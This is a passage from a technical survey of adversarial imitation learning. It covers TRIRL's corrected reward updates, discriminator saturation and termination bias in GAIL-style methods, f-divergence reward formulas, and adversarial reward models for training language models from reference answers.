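where $\beta$ sets how much matching the expert counts relative to entropy. At the solution, the policy is soft-optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$. This formula is circular, because the reward depends on the policy it is supposed to produce. TRIRL therefore approaches it gradually. In round $i$ it moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from the current reward $r_i$ to the scaled log density ratio for the current policy $\pi_i$:

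$$\tilde r_{i+1}=(1-\varepsilon)\,r_i+\varepsilon\beta\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_{\pi_i}}$$

Arenz, Abdulsamad and Neumann introduced this update in 2016 and found it orders of magnitude more efficient than following the gradient. They could apply it only to approximately linear systems with a Gaussian expert distribution. Diwan and colleagues prove that the update direction never points against the gradient of the dual objective. That guarantees an improvement for small enough steps, provided $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for $r_i$, but the proof doesn't show how small $\varepsilon$ has to be.

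Scaling by $\beta$ keeps the reward informative when the policy nearly matches the expert. In the three-action problem, the density ratio approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows, so its logarithm shrinks towards 0, but multiplying the logarithm by $\beta$ offsets this. With $\beta=10$, the final policy has probabilities 0.671, 0.215 and 0.114, and the gaps between the rewards are $10/11$ of those that dual ascent reaches. Unlike GAIL, TRIRL matches the expert closely without lowering the entropy weight, so its reward doesn't flatten.

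#### The policy step and the correction

The policy now maximises return plus entropy under $\tilde r_{i+1}$, subject to a *trust region* that limits its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_i$. Let $\eta\ge0$ be the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, which charges the policy $\eta$ for each unit of divergence. At each decision, the policy maximises the average of

$$\tilde r_{i+1}-\log\pi-\eta\,(\log\pi-\log\pi_i)$$

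plus the value of what follows. Collecting the terms in $\log\pi$ and dividing by $1+\eta$ turns this into an ordinary soft-optimal problem with the reward

$$\frac{1}{1+\eta}\,\tilde r_{i+1}+\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\log\pi_i$$

Because $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for $r_i$, its log-probability is the soft advantage, which equals $r_i$ plus potential shaping. Shaping doesn't affect the soft-optimal policy, so we can replace $\log\pi_i$ with $r_i$. Substituting the formula for $\tilde r_{i+1}$ then gives

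$$r_{i+1}=\Bigl(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\eta}\Bigr)r_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\eta}\,\beta\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_{\pi_i}}$$

This is the original reward update with the step size reduced from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/(1+\eta)$. The trust-region policy is exactly soft-optimal for this corrected reward, so the next round again starts from a matched reward and policy. The first round can start from a reward of zero and a uniform policy, which also match.

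In the three-action example with $\beta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the provisional rewards are 3.71, −2.55 and −6.02. A policy trained fully on them would choose the first action 99.8% of the time, far more often than the expert does. With $\eta=9$, the policy moves only to action probabilities of 0.523, 0.279 and 0.198. Dividing the provisional rewards by ten gives 0.371, −0.255 and −0.602, and the softmax of these values is exactly that policy.

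Trained networks satisfy these conditions only approximately. If $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for $r_i$ plus some error, the same derivation shows that the error carries over to the next policy, multiplied by $\eta/(1+\eta)$. Old errors therefore fade, but they fade slowly when the trust region is tight. With $\eta=9$, a new error of the same size in every round can build up to ten times that size.

#### Why an accurate discriminator helps

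TRIRL estimates the log density ratio with the logit of a classifier like GAIL's. GAIL uses the classifier's output as the reward, so the classifier and policy have to improve at compatible speeds, and a classifier that separates expert and policy samples perfectly gives the policy little guidance. TRIRL uses the estimate to update the reward, and a more accurate estimate brings the update closer to the one in the theorem. Each new estimate also changes only a fraction of the reward, and the trust region limits how far the policy moves in response.

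Diwan and colleagues tested this on Ant by varying the number of discriminator steps per policy step from 0.1 to 20. TRIRL performed well throughout, even with a nearly perfect discriminator, while GAIL was highly sensitive to the ratio of steps. But accuracy here refers to the estimate of the density ratio. A classifier that has memorised a few demonstrations can separate the samples perfectly and still estimate the density ratio badly.

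The reward is a weighted sum of the logits from every past round, so an exact implementation would have to store every discriminator. TRIRL keeps only the most recent ones, usually 80 to 120, and fits a single network to the older part of the reward. The main version updates the policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO, and adds a layer that keeps the policy inside the trust region in every state. This layer produces a different $\eta$ for each state, and TRIRL uses the largest in the batch. That makes the reward steps smaller than necessary and departs from the theorem, which uses one multiplier for a limit on the average divergence. A second version fixes $\eta$ in advance and adds the divergence to the policy's loss, as in the theorem.

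### How well TRIRL imitates

Diwan and colleagues compared TRIRL with earlier methods on eight tasks, with 20 random seeds per method. Five tasks used simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo (HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker, Hopper and Humanoid). In the other three, a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, learned to move about, and a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid, learned to walk and to run. An expert trained with PPO supplied 30 demonstrations for each task except the two on the G1, which used motion-capture recordings without actions, about 35 for walking and 9 for running.

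TRIRL's *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the runs, was 0.79 across all tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. TRIRL with a fixed $\eta$ scored 0.63. GAIL was next at 0.33, followed by LSIQ, an extension of IQ-Learn, at 0.18 and AIRL at 0.17.

The aggregate leaves out successor feature matching, which was a stronger competitor on the MuJoCo tasks. Successor feature matching had a mean score of 0.64 across the five tasks, compared with 0.90 for TRIRL. It scored slightly higher than TRIRL on HalfCheetah (1.07 to 1.05) and trailed by the most on Ant (0.36 to 1.00).

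In the ablations, the reward correction appears to account for much of the gain. TRIRL performed poorly without it, even with the trust-region layer and the stored discriminators. GAIL with the same trust-region layer also did poorly. Computing a separate multiplier for each state usually made little difference, and fitting the older part of the reward to one network had only a small effect. The fixed-$\eta$ version was a reasonable substitute on the MuJoCo tasks but did badly on the G1, apparently because it enforces the trust region less strictly.

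Performance changed little as $\beta$ varied from 10 to 100,000. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.99 lowered the score on Walker from 0.75 to 0.68 and had a similarly mild effect on Ant and HalfCheetah. Even with one stored discriminator, TRIRL beat GAIL on the three tasks tested.

TRIRL needs more computation than adversarial methods. On Ant, TRIRL with 100 stored discriminators took 82 seconds per million steps, compared with 51 seconds for GAIL. Across all tasks, TRIRL used 7.6 gigabytes of graphics memory on average, while GAIL used 1.1.

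### Retraining and transfer

If a policy is soft-optimal for its reward, a new policy trained on that reward from scratch should behave the same way. Diwan and colleagues tested this by freezing each learned reward and training a new policy on it from a different random start. They repeated the test in changed environments, using the mirrored maze and disabled ant from the AIRL experiments and adding a HalfCheetah running against a 5 m/s wind or under Martian gravity.

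| Task | TRIRL: training | AIRL: training | TRIRL: retraining | AIRL: retraining | TRIRL: transfer | AIRL: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah, wind | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah, Mars | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.12 | – | – |

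The two HalfCheetah rows have the same training and retraining results. On Hopper, AIRL produced the better policy during training, contrary to the paper's statement that TRIRL had the best training performance. But a policy retrained on AIRL's reward scored only 0.12, compared with 0.36 for one retrained on TRIRL's. A good policy at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of a good reward. The gap is consistent with the forgetting that Fu and colleagues described.

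TRIRL's rewards are not fully reusable either. Policies retrained with them scored below the originals on every task, and the score on Ant fell from 0.91 to 0.63. Only the maze result came close to what the theorem predicts. The higher transfer score on Ant doesn't mean the damaged robot ran better, because scores are measured relative to a separate expert in each environment.

These runs also used a different version of TRIRL from the main comparison, one with a feature encoder and a reward linear in the encoded features. This version did worse during training, scoring 0.49 on Hopper compared with 0.81 for the standard version. Diwan and colleagues report that well-chosen features can greatly improve the learned reward, so we cannot tell from the table how much of TRIRL's advantage over AIRL comes from the corrected reward updates and how much from the features.

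NEAR learns a fixed reward from the demonstrations before training a policy, so it avoids the retraining problem. But its policies were weak, with retraining scores between 0.09 and 0.46. Diwan and colleagues say that NEAR usually needs more demonstrations than they provided.

TRIRL's main practical difficulty is choosing the size of the trust region. Training may fail to converge if the region is too large, and can take prohibitively long if it is too small. The fixed-$\eta$ version is harder to tune because the right value of $\eta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Even with exact updates, demonstrations from a single environment would still leave the reward ambiguous.

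## Why discriminator rewards fail in practice, and the repairs

GAIL and most of its descendants, unlike TRIRL, compute the policy's reward directly from the discriminator's output. Any flaw in the discriminator, or in the formula that turns its output into a reward, therefore affects the policy's training.

### Saturation

Early in training, the policy behaves nothing like the expert, and a neural network can often separate their samples perfectly. Suppose the expert always holds a robot's knee at exactly 30 degrees, while one policy holds it at 31 degrees and another at 80. The best discriminator outputs $D=0$ for both policies, so both receive zero reward under GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$, even though the first is much closer to the expert.

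Arjovsky and Bottou proved a similar result for image generators in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). If real and generated samples occupy separate regions, or thin surfaces that merely cross, a perfect discriminator exists whose slope is zero at almost every sample. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then stays at its maximum, $\log 2$, however close the two sets are. To test this, they trained a generator for up to 25 passes through the data, froze it and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in under 50 steps, even when the images looked good.

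The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because an imitation learner doesn't use the discriminator's slope. Its problem is that all its actions receive nearly the same reward. Under GAIL's formula, two policy samples with logits of −6 and −8 receive 0.0025 and 0.0003, a difference too small to detect given the noise in estimated returns. Using the logit itself as the reward would preserve the gap of 2. But once the discriminator labels both samples confidently, its loss hardly depends on which logit is lower, so the gap may not reflect any real difference between the samples.

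The usual repairs limit how steeply the logit $f$ can change with the discriminator's input $x$. A *gradient penalty* adds the term

$$\lambda\bigl(\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert-k\bigr)^2$$

to the classifier's loss, often at points between an expert sample and a policy sample, with $k$ set to 0 or 1. The logit then can't jump from "policy" to "expert" within one degree of knee angle. It has to climb gradually, so 31 degrees scores higher than 80. *Spectral normalisation* imposes a hard limit on the slope by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value.

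*ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, combines a gradient penalty with fixed discriminator targets of +1 for reference motion and −1 for the policy's motion, which keep the output from growing without limit. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) clips $D$ to between 0.01 and 0.99. This caps GAIL's reward at 4.6, but all fully saturated samples still earn the same amount, so the reward still gives no direction for improving the policy there. The paper also measures how far each episode's return strays from its moving average. Returns under its method, RAIL, strayed less than GAIL's on three simulated robots (3.5 against 6.4 on Hopper) but more on Ant (14.8 against 10.1).

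Researchers disagree about whether a limit on the slope is necessary. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, called it indispensable for methods that learn from stored samples. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, got excellent results without any explicit regulariser on four of the same simulated robots. Their unregularised discriminators worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which they suspect acts as a regulariser itself. Explicit regularisation helped on harder tasks, such as Humanoid.

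Another repair makes the expert and policy samples overlap more. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains two policies for a humanoid robot at the same time. A tracking policy follows recorded human motion frame by frame, and a task policy learns from a discriminator to move as the tracking policy does. In one experiment, the researchers froze a well-trained tracking policy and varied the random noise in its actions. Without noise, the discriminator's logits for the two policies' samples first converged and then rapidly separated. When the noise matched the task policy's own, with a standard deviation of 0.05, both sets of logits settled close to zero. But the task policy followed the reference most accurately at a noise level of 0.03. Noise also degrades the demonstrations, and at 0.1 the tracking policy's success rate fell to zero.

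*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) has the same difficulty when none of the policy's trajectories resembles the expert's, because its gradient depends on how density ratios vary among the policy's trajectories. It therefore computes the gradient on an equal mixture of policy and expert trajectories. This biases the gradient, but the bias disappears as the policy approaches the expert.

### Rewards that prolong or shorten a run

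In many tasks a run can end early, because a robot falls over or reaches its goal. Most implementations implicitly give zero reward for every step after that. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so the policy gains by keeping the run going. With the alternative $\log D$, which is always negative, the policy gains by ending the run.

Suppose a walking robot matches the expert perfectly, with $D=0.5$ at every step and a discount factor of 0.99. Under the reward $\log D$, it receives −0.69 per step, or −69 in total. If it instead throws itself to the ground and the discriminator assigns $D=0.01$, it receives −4.6 once and the run ends. Under $-\log(1-D)$, staying upright gives a total of +69.

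In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much of GAIL's success can come from this bonus. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The policy still reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

The bonus does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In their example, the expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal, where the run ends. The discriminator compares the expert with a policy that returns to the start once before finishing. The best $D$ is 1/2 for the step from start to middle, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and zero for the step back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and zero. The middle column of the table gives the resulting returns.

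| Route | Zero reward after the end | Learned reward after the end |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1.78 | 70.0 |
| Back to the start once, then to the goal | 2.44 | 69.0 |
| Back and forth forever | 34.8 | 20.5 |

The best policy for the first set of rewards never reaches the goal. The direct route would have a higher return than wandering forever only if the discriminator's reward for the last step were more than 34, which requires a $D$ within about $10^{-15}$ of one.

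Kostrikov and colleagues repair this by adding an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the run ends and never leaves. They add it to both the expert's and the policy's recordings, with an extra input to mark it, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. If its reward is $r_{\text{abs}}$, the return from the last real step $T$ becomes

$$r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\,r_{\text{abs}}}{1-\gamma}$$

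In the example, the expert reaches the absorbing state sooner, so it spends slightly more discounted time there than the policy does. This gives $D=0.505$ and a reward of 0.70 per step from then on. The direct route now has the highest return (last column). Kostrikov and colleagues let the critic learn the absorbing state's value from the added transitions, because inserting the formula directly made training much less stable.

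The repair also worked in a test on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and the always-positive reward, the arm failed completely without the absorbing state and quickly learned the task with it. The logit reward can take either sign, but it needs the repair too, because the discriminator easily recognises the policy's samples early in training. Most rewards are then negative, and the agent learns to end the run.

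Some designers choose the bias deliberately. Because negative rewards can shorten episodes, Zhang and colleagues convert the logit $z$ into the reward $0.25\,(\max(z,-2)+2)$, which is never negative.

### How the formula changes the divergence

The formula that turns $D$ into a reward also determines which difference between expert and policy the training reduces. Let $u=\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ be the density ratio, with both occupancy measures rescaled to sum to one. With the best discriminator, $u$ is the exponential of the logit. An *f-divergence* measures the mismatch as

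$$D_f=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,f\bigl(u(s,a)\bigr)$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. If the policy changes its occupancy by a small amount $\delta\rho_\pi$, the divergence changes by the sum of $[f(u)-u f'(u)]\,\delta\rho_\pi$. Under a fixed reward $g(u)$, the return changes by the sum of $g(u)\,\delta\rho_\pi$. A policy step that raises the return therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount if

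$$g(u)=u f'(u)-f(u)$$

up to a constant, which has no effect if all runs have the same length. Differentiating gives $g'(u)=u f''(u)$, so $f$ is convex exactly when the reward rises with $u$. Any reward that increases with the logit therefore minimises some f-divergence, provided the discriminator is optimal and the policy steps are small.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses this framework to compare existing algorithms. The table shows four formulas, where $\ell$ is the logit, and the rewards they give in the three-action example when the policy is uniform and the expert's frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

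| Reward | Divergence | Rewards for the three actions |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Jensen–Shannon | 1.13, 0.47, 0.26 |
| Logit, $\ell$ | Kullback–Leibler from policy to expert | 0.74, −0.51, −1.20 |
| $\log D$ | Kullback–Leibler from policy to expert, minus twice Jensen–Shannon | −0.39, −0.98, −1.47 |
| $-\ell e^{\ell}$ (FAIRL) | Intended: Kullback–Leibler from expert to policy | −1.56, 0.31, 0.36 |

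The Kullback–Leibler divergence from policy to expert is infinite if the policy ever does something the expert never does, but smaller if the policy only omits part of the expert's behaviour. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric between these two errors and never exceeds $\log 2$.

Ghasemipour and colleagues write GAIL's reward as $\log D$ and pair it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that divergence corresponds to $-\log(1-D)$. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) warns that the equivalent loss for image generators includes the Jensen–Shannon term with the wrong sign, which pushes the distributions apart. But the function $f$ that defines the combined divergence is still convex, so the loss is still at its minimum when the two distributions match.

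FAIRL, which Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed, is the exception. For the divergence it targets, the formula above gives the reward $u$. They rejected that reward because its average under any policy is always one, which would leave nothing to learn from. This is true if the learner recomputes $u$ for every candidate policy, but a policy step holds the reward fixed. Their replacement, $-\ell e^{\ell}$, has the right average value, but it doesn't always rise with the logit. It peaks where the policy visits a pair about 2.7 times as often as the expert, and falls as the logit rises further. In the three-action example, it is highest for the action the expert takes least often.

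FAIRL nevertheless worked well in its original paper, perhaps because most logits were below −1, where its reward still rises with the logit. With four demonstrations of HalfCheetah, it scored 7,924, compared with 8,043 for the logit reward and −62 for behavioural cloning. The paper concluded that matching the expert's states matters much more than the direction of the divergence. The evidence about direction is weak, since FAIRL's policy steps don't follow the divergence it is named for. FAIRL also needed reward scales of 64 to 256, while the logit reward used 2 to 16. Orsini and colleagues dropped FAIRL after it did much worse than the other formulas in their initial experiment.

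### Irrelevant cues and too few demonstrations

A discriminator uses any difference that separates expert samples from policy samples, whether or not the difference matters for the task. For humanoid robots, for example, engineers usually convert human motion capture into robot poses before training, without simulating the physics. In the converted motion, feet may slide or sink into the ground, and joints may move in ways the motors can't produce. No policy can reproduce these faults, so the discriminator can always use them to recognise the expert.

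Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 motion clips and three simulated characters. Their baseline was *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), a widely used variant of GAIL that scores short stretches of motion. Replacing the converted clips with a recording of a simulated robot performing them narrowed the gap between expert and policy logits on 10 of the 12. Their method, in which the tracking policy keeps supplying fresh samples, had the smallest gap on all 12. But it followed the reference more accurately than AMP on only seven clips, and training on the fixed recording did so on six. The largest gains came on cartwheels and kicks, whereas the robot could already perform the converted running and walking motions.

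The difference was greater when the robot also had a task to complete. With a simple task reward, AMP never learned to climb onto a box in simulation, and the robot got stuck propped on its head when trying to stand up from the floor. The new method's policy climbed a real platform 0.56 metres high, 40% higher than the one in the reference motion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that saturation may have caused AMP's failures, though they did not isolate its effect on these tasks.

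The discriminator can also tell the policy from the expert by the size of its actions. *KlaskTron-IL* suggests this may explain its own poor GAIL run. Its discriminator received one moment at a time, and the paper proposes adding a short history so that it can judge movement as well as position.

Removing an input from the discriminator is a simple repair. Orsini and colleagues found that, for most tasks with computer-generated demonstrations, a discriminator does better when it receives actions as well as states. With human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail, it did better without the actions. People pause to think, and some of the recordings ran longer than the 200 steps allowed to the policy. The policy may therefore have had to make the same movements at a different speed, and the discriminator could have detected that difference from the actions.

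A small set of demonstrations makes memorisation easier. In continuous tasks almost no state occurs twice, so a large network can learn to accept the recorded points and reject everything near them. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularisation all helped more on the human data than on computer-generated data. The best regulariser for both human tasks was *PUGAIL*. Ordinary training labels every policy sample as negative, even after the policy has become good. PUGAIL instead assumes that a set share of the policy's samples, 70% in the best setting for most tasks, are as good as the expert's. This weakens the pressure on the discriminator to find some trivial difference between the two.

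Other methods give the discriminator better features to start from. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) trains these features on two kinds of extra task: predicting what happens next, and using deliberately corrupted inputs to suppress irrelevant detail. The prediction task alone helped slightly on HalfCheetah and Walker but not on Ant. *FAIL* (2026), which applies adversarial imitation to image generation, builds its discriminator from the pretrained image model and trains this discriminator alone before the policy starts to learn.

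### Reusing old samples

GAIL discards the policy's samples after each round and can need 25 million environment steps. Replacing TRPO with PPO reduces this to about 10 million in one of Kostrikov and colleagues' comparisons. Their method stores every transition in a *replay buffer* and trains both the policy and the discriminator on samples from it. Each time the learner draws a stored transition, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator. The method needed about a tenth as many steps as GAIL on average and beat it on every task within the first million.

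Reusing old samples means that the policy half of the reward gradient is averaged over a buffer of behaviour from all earlier policies, so the discriminator learns the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the buffer's. Suppose the policy in the three-action example has reached the expert's frequencies, but half the buffer still comes from the uniform policy. The correct reward gradient is zero, but the gradient computed from the buffer is 0.183, −0.067 and −0.117, and the best logits are 0.30, −0.29 and −0.77. These rewards push the policy towards choosing the first action more often than the expert's 70%.

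Importance weights, as in guided cost learning, could correct this. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out because the policy's and the buffer's densities are hard to estimate and the weights can make the updates very noisy. They found that the method worked well without them. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the largest possible buffer for the discriminator's negative examples worked best. Old samples also reduce the forgetting that Fu and colleagues described. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses replay to reduce forgetting in language-model training too.

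AIRL's classifier is less compatible with a replay buffer because it subtracts the log-probability of an action under the current policy, which is the right correction only if that policy produced the sample. Orsini and colleagues found that this subtraction significantly hurt performance, mainly when combined with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored samples.

### The 2021 comparison of design choices

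By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of modifications to GAIL but had rarely tested them together. Orsini and colleagues implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five tasks used the standard simulated robots, and the other five used a simulated five-fingered hand. Two of the hand tasks used human demonstrations. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the learner saw every twentieth state-action pair from them.

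In the first experiment, the researchers trained more than 120,000 agents, drawing 57 settings independently at random for each. After removing the clearly bad options, they trained another 250,000 agents with 43 settings still varying. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of performance, averaged over training, among all the agents that used it. This estimates what a user could expect after trying about 13 random configurations. Because the other settings also vary, the result depends less on one lucky combination than it would in a test that changes a single setting.

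The absorbing state was crucial on tasks where runs could end early. Without it, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas on those tasks. Adding it removed this advantage, and the logit then did best with computer-generated demonstrations and $-\log(1-D)$ with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded divergence works better when the policy can't match a person exactly, but they had only two tasks with human demonstrations on which to test this.

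Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay, standard tools but apparently new to adversarial imitation, did about as well as the gradient penalty. Rescaling the inputs to a common range often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task.

Two obvious shortcuts helped little. Starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had suggested, gave an early lead that quickly disappeared because the untrained critic and discriminator degraded the policy. Adding expert transitions to the policy's training batches brought only minor gains, and on Humanoid, even one expert transition for every 256 of the policy's own significantly hurt performance.

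### A formula found by a language model

People wrote all the formulas in the 2021 comparison. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for a better one. The search started with the four formulas in the table above, written as code. In each generation, the program picked random pairs of formulas and gave them to the model with their scores, and the model wrote new formulas that combined them. To score a formula, the researchers trained a policy with it and measured the *Wasserstein distance* between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, which is roughly how far one set of samples has to move to become the other. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this distance still shows how far apart the sets are when they don't overlap.

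The search tried 200 formulas in three hours, all on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The best was

$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,\bigl[\tanh(\ell)+1\bigr]$$

DAIL is an imitation learner that uses a reward function found by search. On the game used for that search, its distance to the expert was 20% smaller than GAIL's and its normalised return was 12.5% higher.

| Logit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
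|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's reward | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 2.127 |
| DAIL's reward | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.865 |

Most logits during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour. GAIL's reward for such behaviour is 18% of its reward for a perfect match, while DAIL's is less than 1%. DAIL's reward also never exceeds one. Each factor of the formula did worse alone than the product did, and a second independent search produced curves of very similar shape.

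They then tested the formula on two other simplified Atari games and five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per task and 16 runs per method. DAIL clearly beat all four earlier formulas on the games. Part of its lead over the logit and $\log D$ rewards probably comes from termination bias, because the games could end early and the logit reward is mostly negative, while $\log D$ is always negative. GAIL is the fairer comparison because its reward is positive, like DAIL's. On the robots, where every run had a fixed length, DAIL had the best mean score but a slightly lower median than the logit reward.

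The formula increases with the logit, so by the rule derived earlier it minimises a valid f-divergence, under the same assumptions that GAIL needs. This contradicts Chirra and colleagues, who say that the formula lacks theoretical guarantees because it matches no such divergence.

The formula's advantage depends on the regulariser. The table shows average scores on the three games, where the expert scores 1.

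| Regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus for the discriminator | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Spectral normalisation, the best choice overall in the 2021 study, gave GAIL its worst score here, even though these runs used the settings that study recommended. The study had tuned those settings on robot control rather than games.

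## Language models trained from example answers

A language model is also a policy. Each action adds one *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Developers usually teach a model from example answers by *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behavioural cloning because it raises the probability of each token in those answers. Since 2024, several groups have instead trained a reward model on the difference between the example answers and the language model's own, then used reinforcement learning to increase the reward its answers receive.

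### The gradient for text

Most of this work scores a whole answer at once. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r_\theta(x,y)$ its reward. The expert $\pi_E$, who may be a person or a stronger model, wrote one *reference answer* for each prompt. In place of the entropy bonus, the policy pays a penalty for moving away from a starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[r_\theta(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

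If $\pi_0$ gave every answer the same probability, the penalty would equal the entropy bonus up to a constant. The best policy is again a softmax of the rewards, now weighted by the starting model:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

The log-probability of a reference answer is therefore $\log\pi_0+r_\theta/\beta-\log Z(x)$. The derivative of $\log Z(x)$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta/\beta$ under the policy, so the likelihood of the reference answers rises along

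$$\frac1\beta\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

This is the reward gradient, with both averages taken over the same prompts. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) derive it this way in *Escaping the Verifier*, but then sample from the current policy instead of the soft-optimal one. Incomplete policy training therefore causes an error in the gradient here too.

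The learned reward depends on the starting model. The three actions of the worked example can stand for three possible answers to one prompt, which the expert gives with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the starting model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\beta=1$, the gradient reaches zero at rewards of 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69, up to a shared constant. Each reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the starting model's probability. If the starting model already matched the expert, every answer would get the same reward. Because the reward reflects the change this particular model needs, training a different model on it would not generally reproduce the expert.

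### What text makes easier and harder

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, note that text generation has deterministic transitions, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The trajectory and causal versions of maximum entropy therefore coincide. Sampling is also easy, because a model can answer the same prompt many times.

Most recent systems exploit this with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged, so the unknown $Z(x)$ doesn't affect them.

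The space of possible answers is much larger than anything in the control tasks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and the data usually contain one reference answer per prompt. The reward model has to generalise from very few examples, and it can pick up irrelevant cues such as length, formatting and recurring phrases. When *Right in the Right Way* trained a discriminator on whole short stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training was more stable when the discriminator was given summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

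Supervised fine-tuning is also difficult because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, while reference answers rarely include any. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and Cai and colleagues point out that this sum can't be computed. A reward model avoids the problem because it scores only the final answer. Reinforcement learning then increases the probability of the reasoning that came before high-scoring answers. This is probably the best argument for adversarial training over supervised fine-tuning on such data.

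### Comparison with preference reward models

Developers have trained reward models for language models since well before this work, mostly from people's choices between two answers. The usual assumption, called the *Bradley–Terry model*, is that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Raising the log-probability of an observed choice moves the parameters along

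$$\bigl[1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\bigr]\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta r_w-\nabla_\theta r_l\bigr)$$

The first factor is the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong choice, so it shrinks in the same way as the weights in GAIL's discriminator. The second factor is the same difference as in the reward gradient, with the preferred answer replacing the expert's behaviour and the rejected answer replacing the policy's.

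We can use this loss without any human choices by always treating the reference answer as the winner and the policy's as the loser. The label then means something different. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choice depends only on the true rewards of the two answers, so enough comparisons recover those rewards whichever answers people saw. Whether an answer came from the expert depends on how often each source writes it. Suppose one of $y$ and $y'$ came from the expert and the other from a distribution $q$. The odds that $y$ is the expert's are

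$$\pi_E(y\mid x)\,q(y'\mid x)\ :\ \pi_E(y'\mid x)\,q(y\mid x)$$

The best reward is therefore $\log(\pi_E/q)$ plus a constant for each prompt, as Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. This is the logit of GAIL's best discriminator, and it likewise flattens as the policy approaches the expert. If the expert and the policy use an irritating phrase equally often, this reward neither favours nor penalises it, while a reward trained on preferences can still penalise it.

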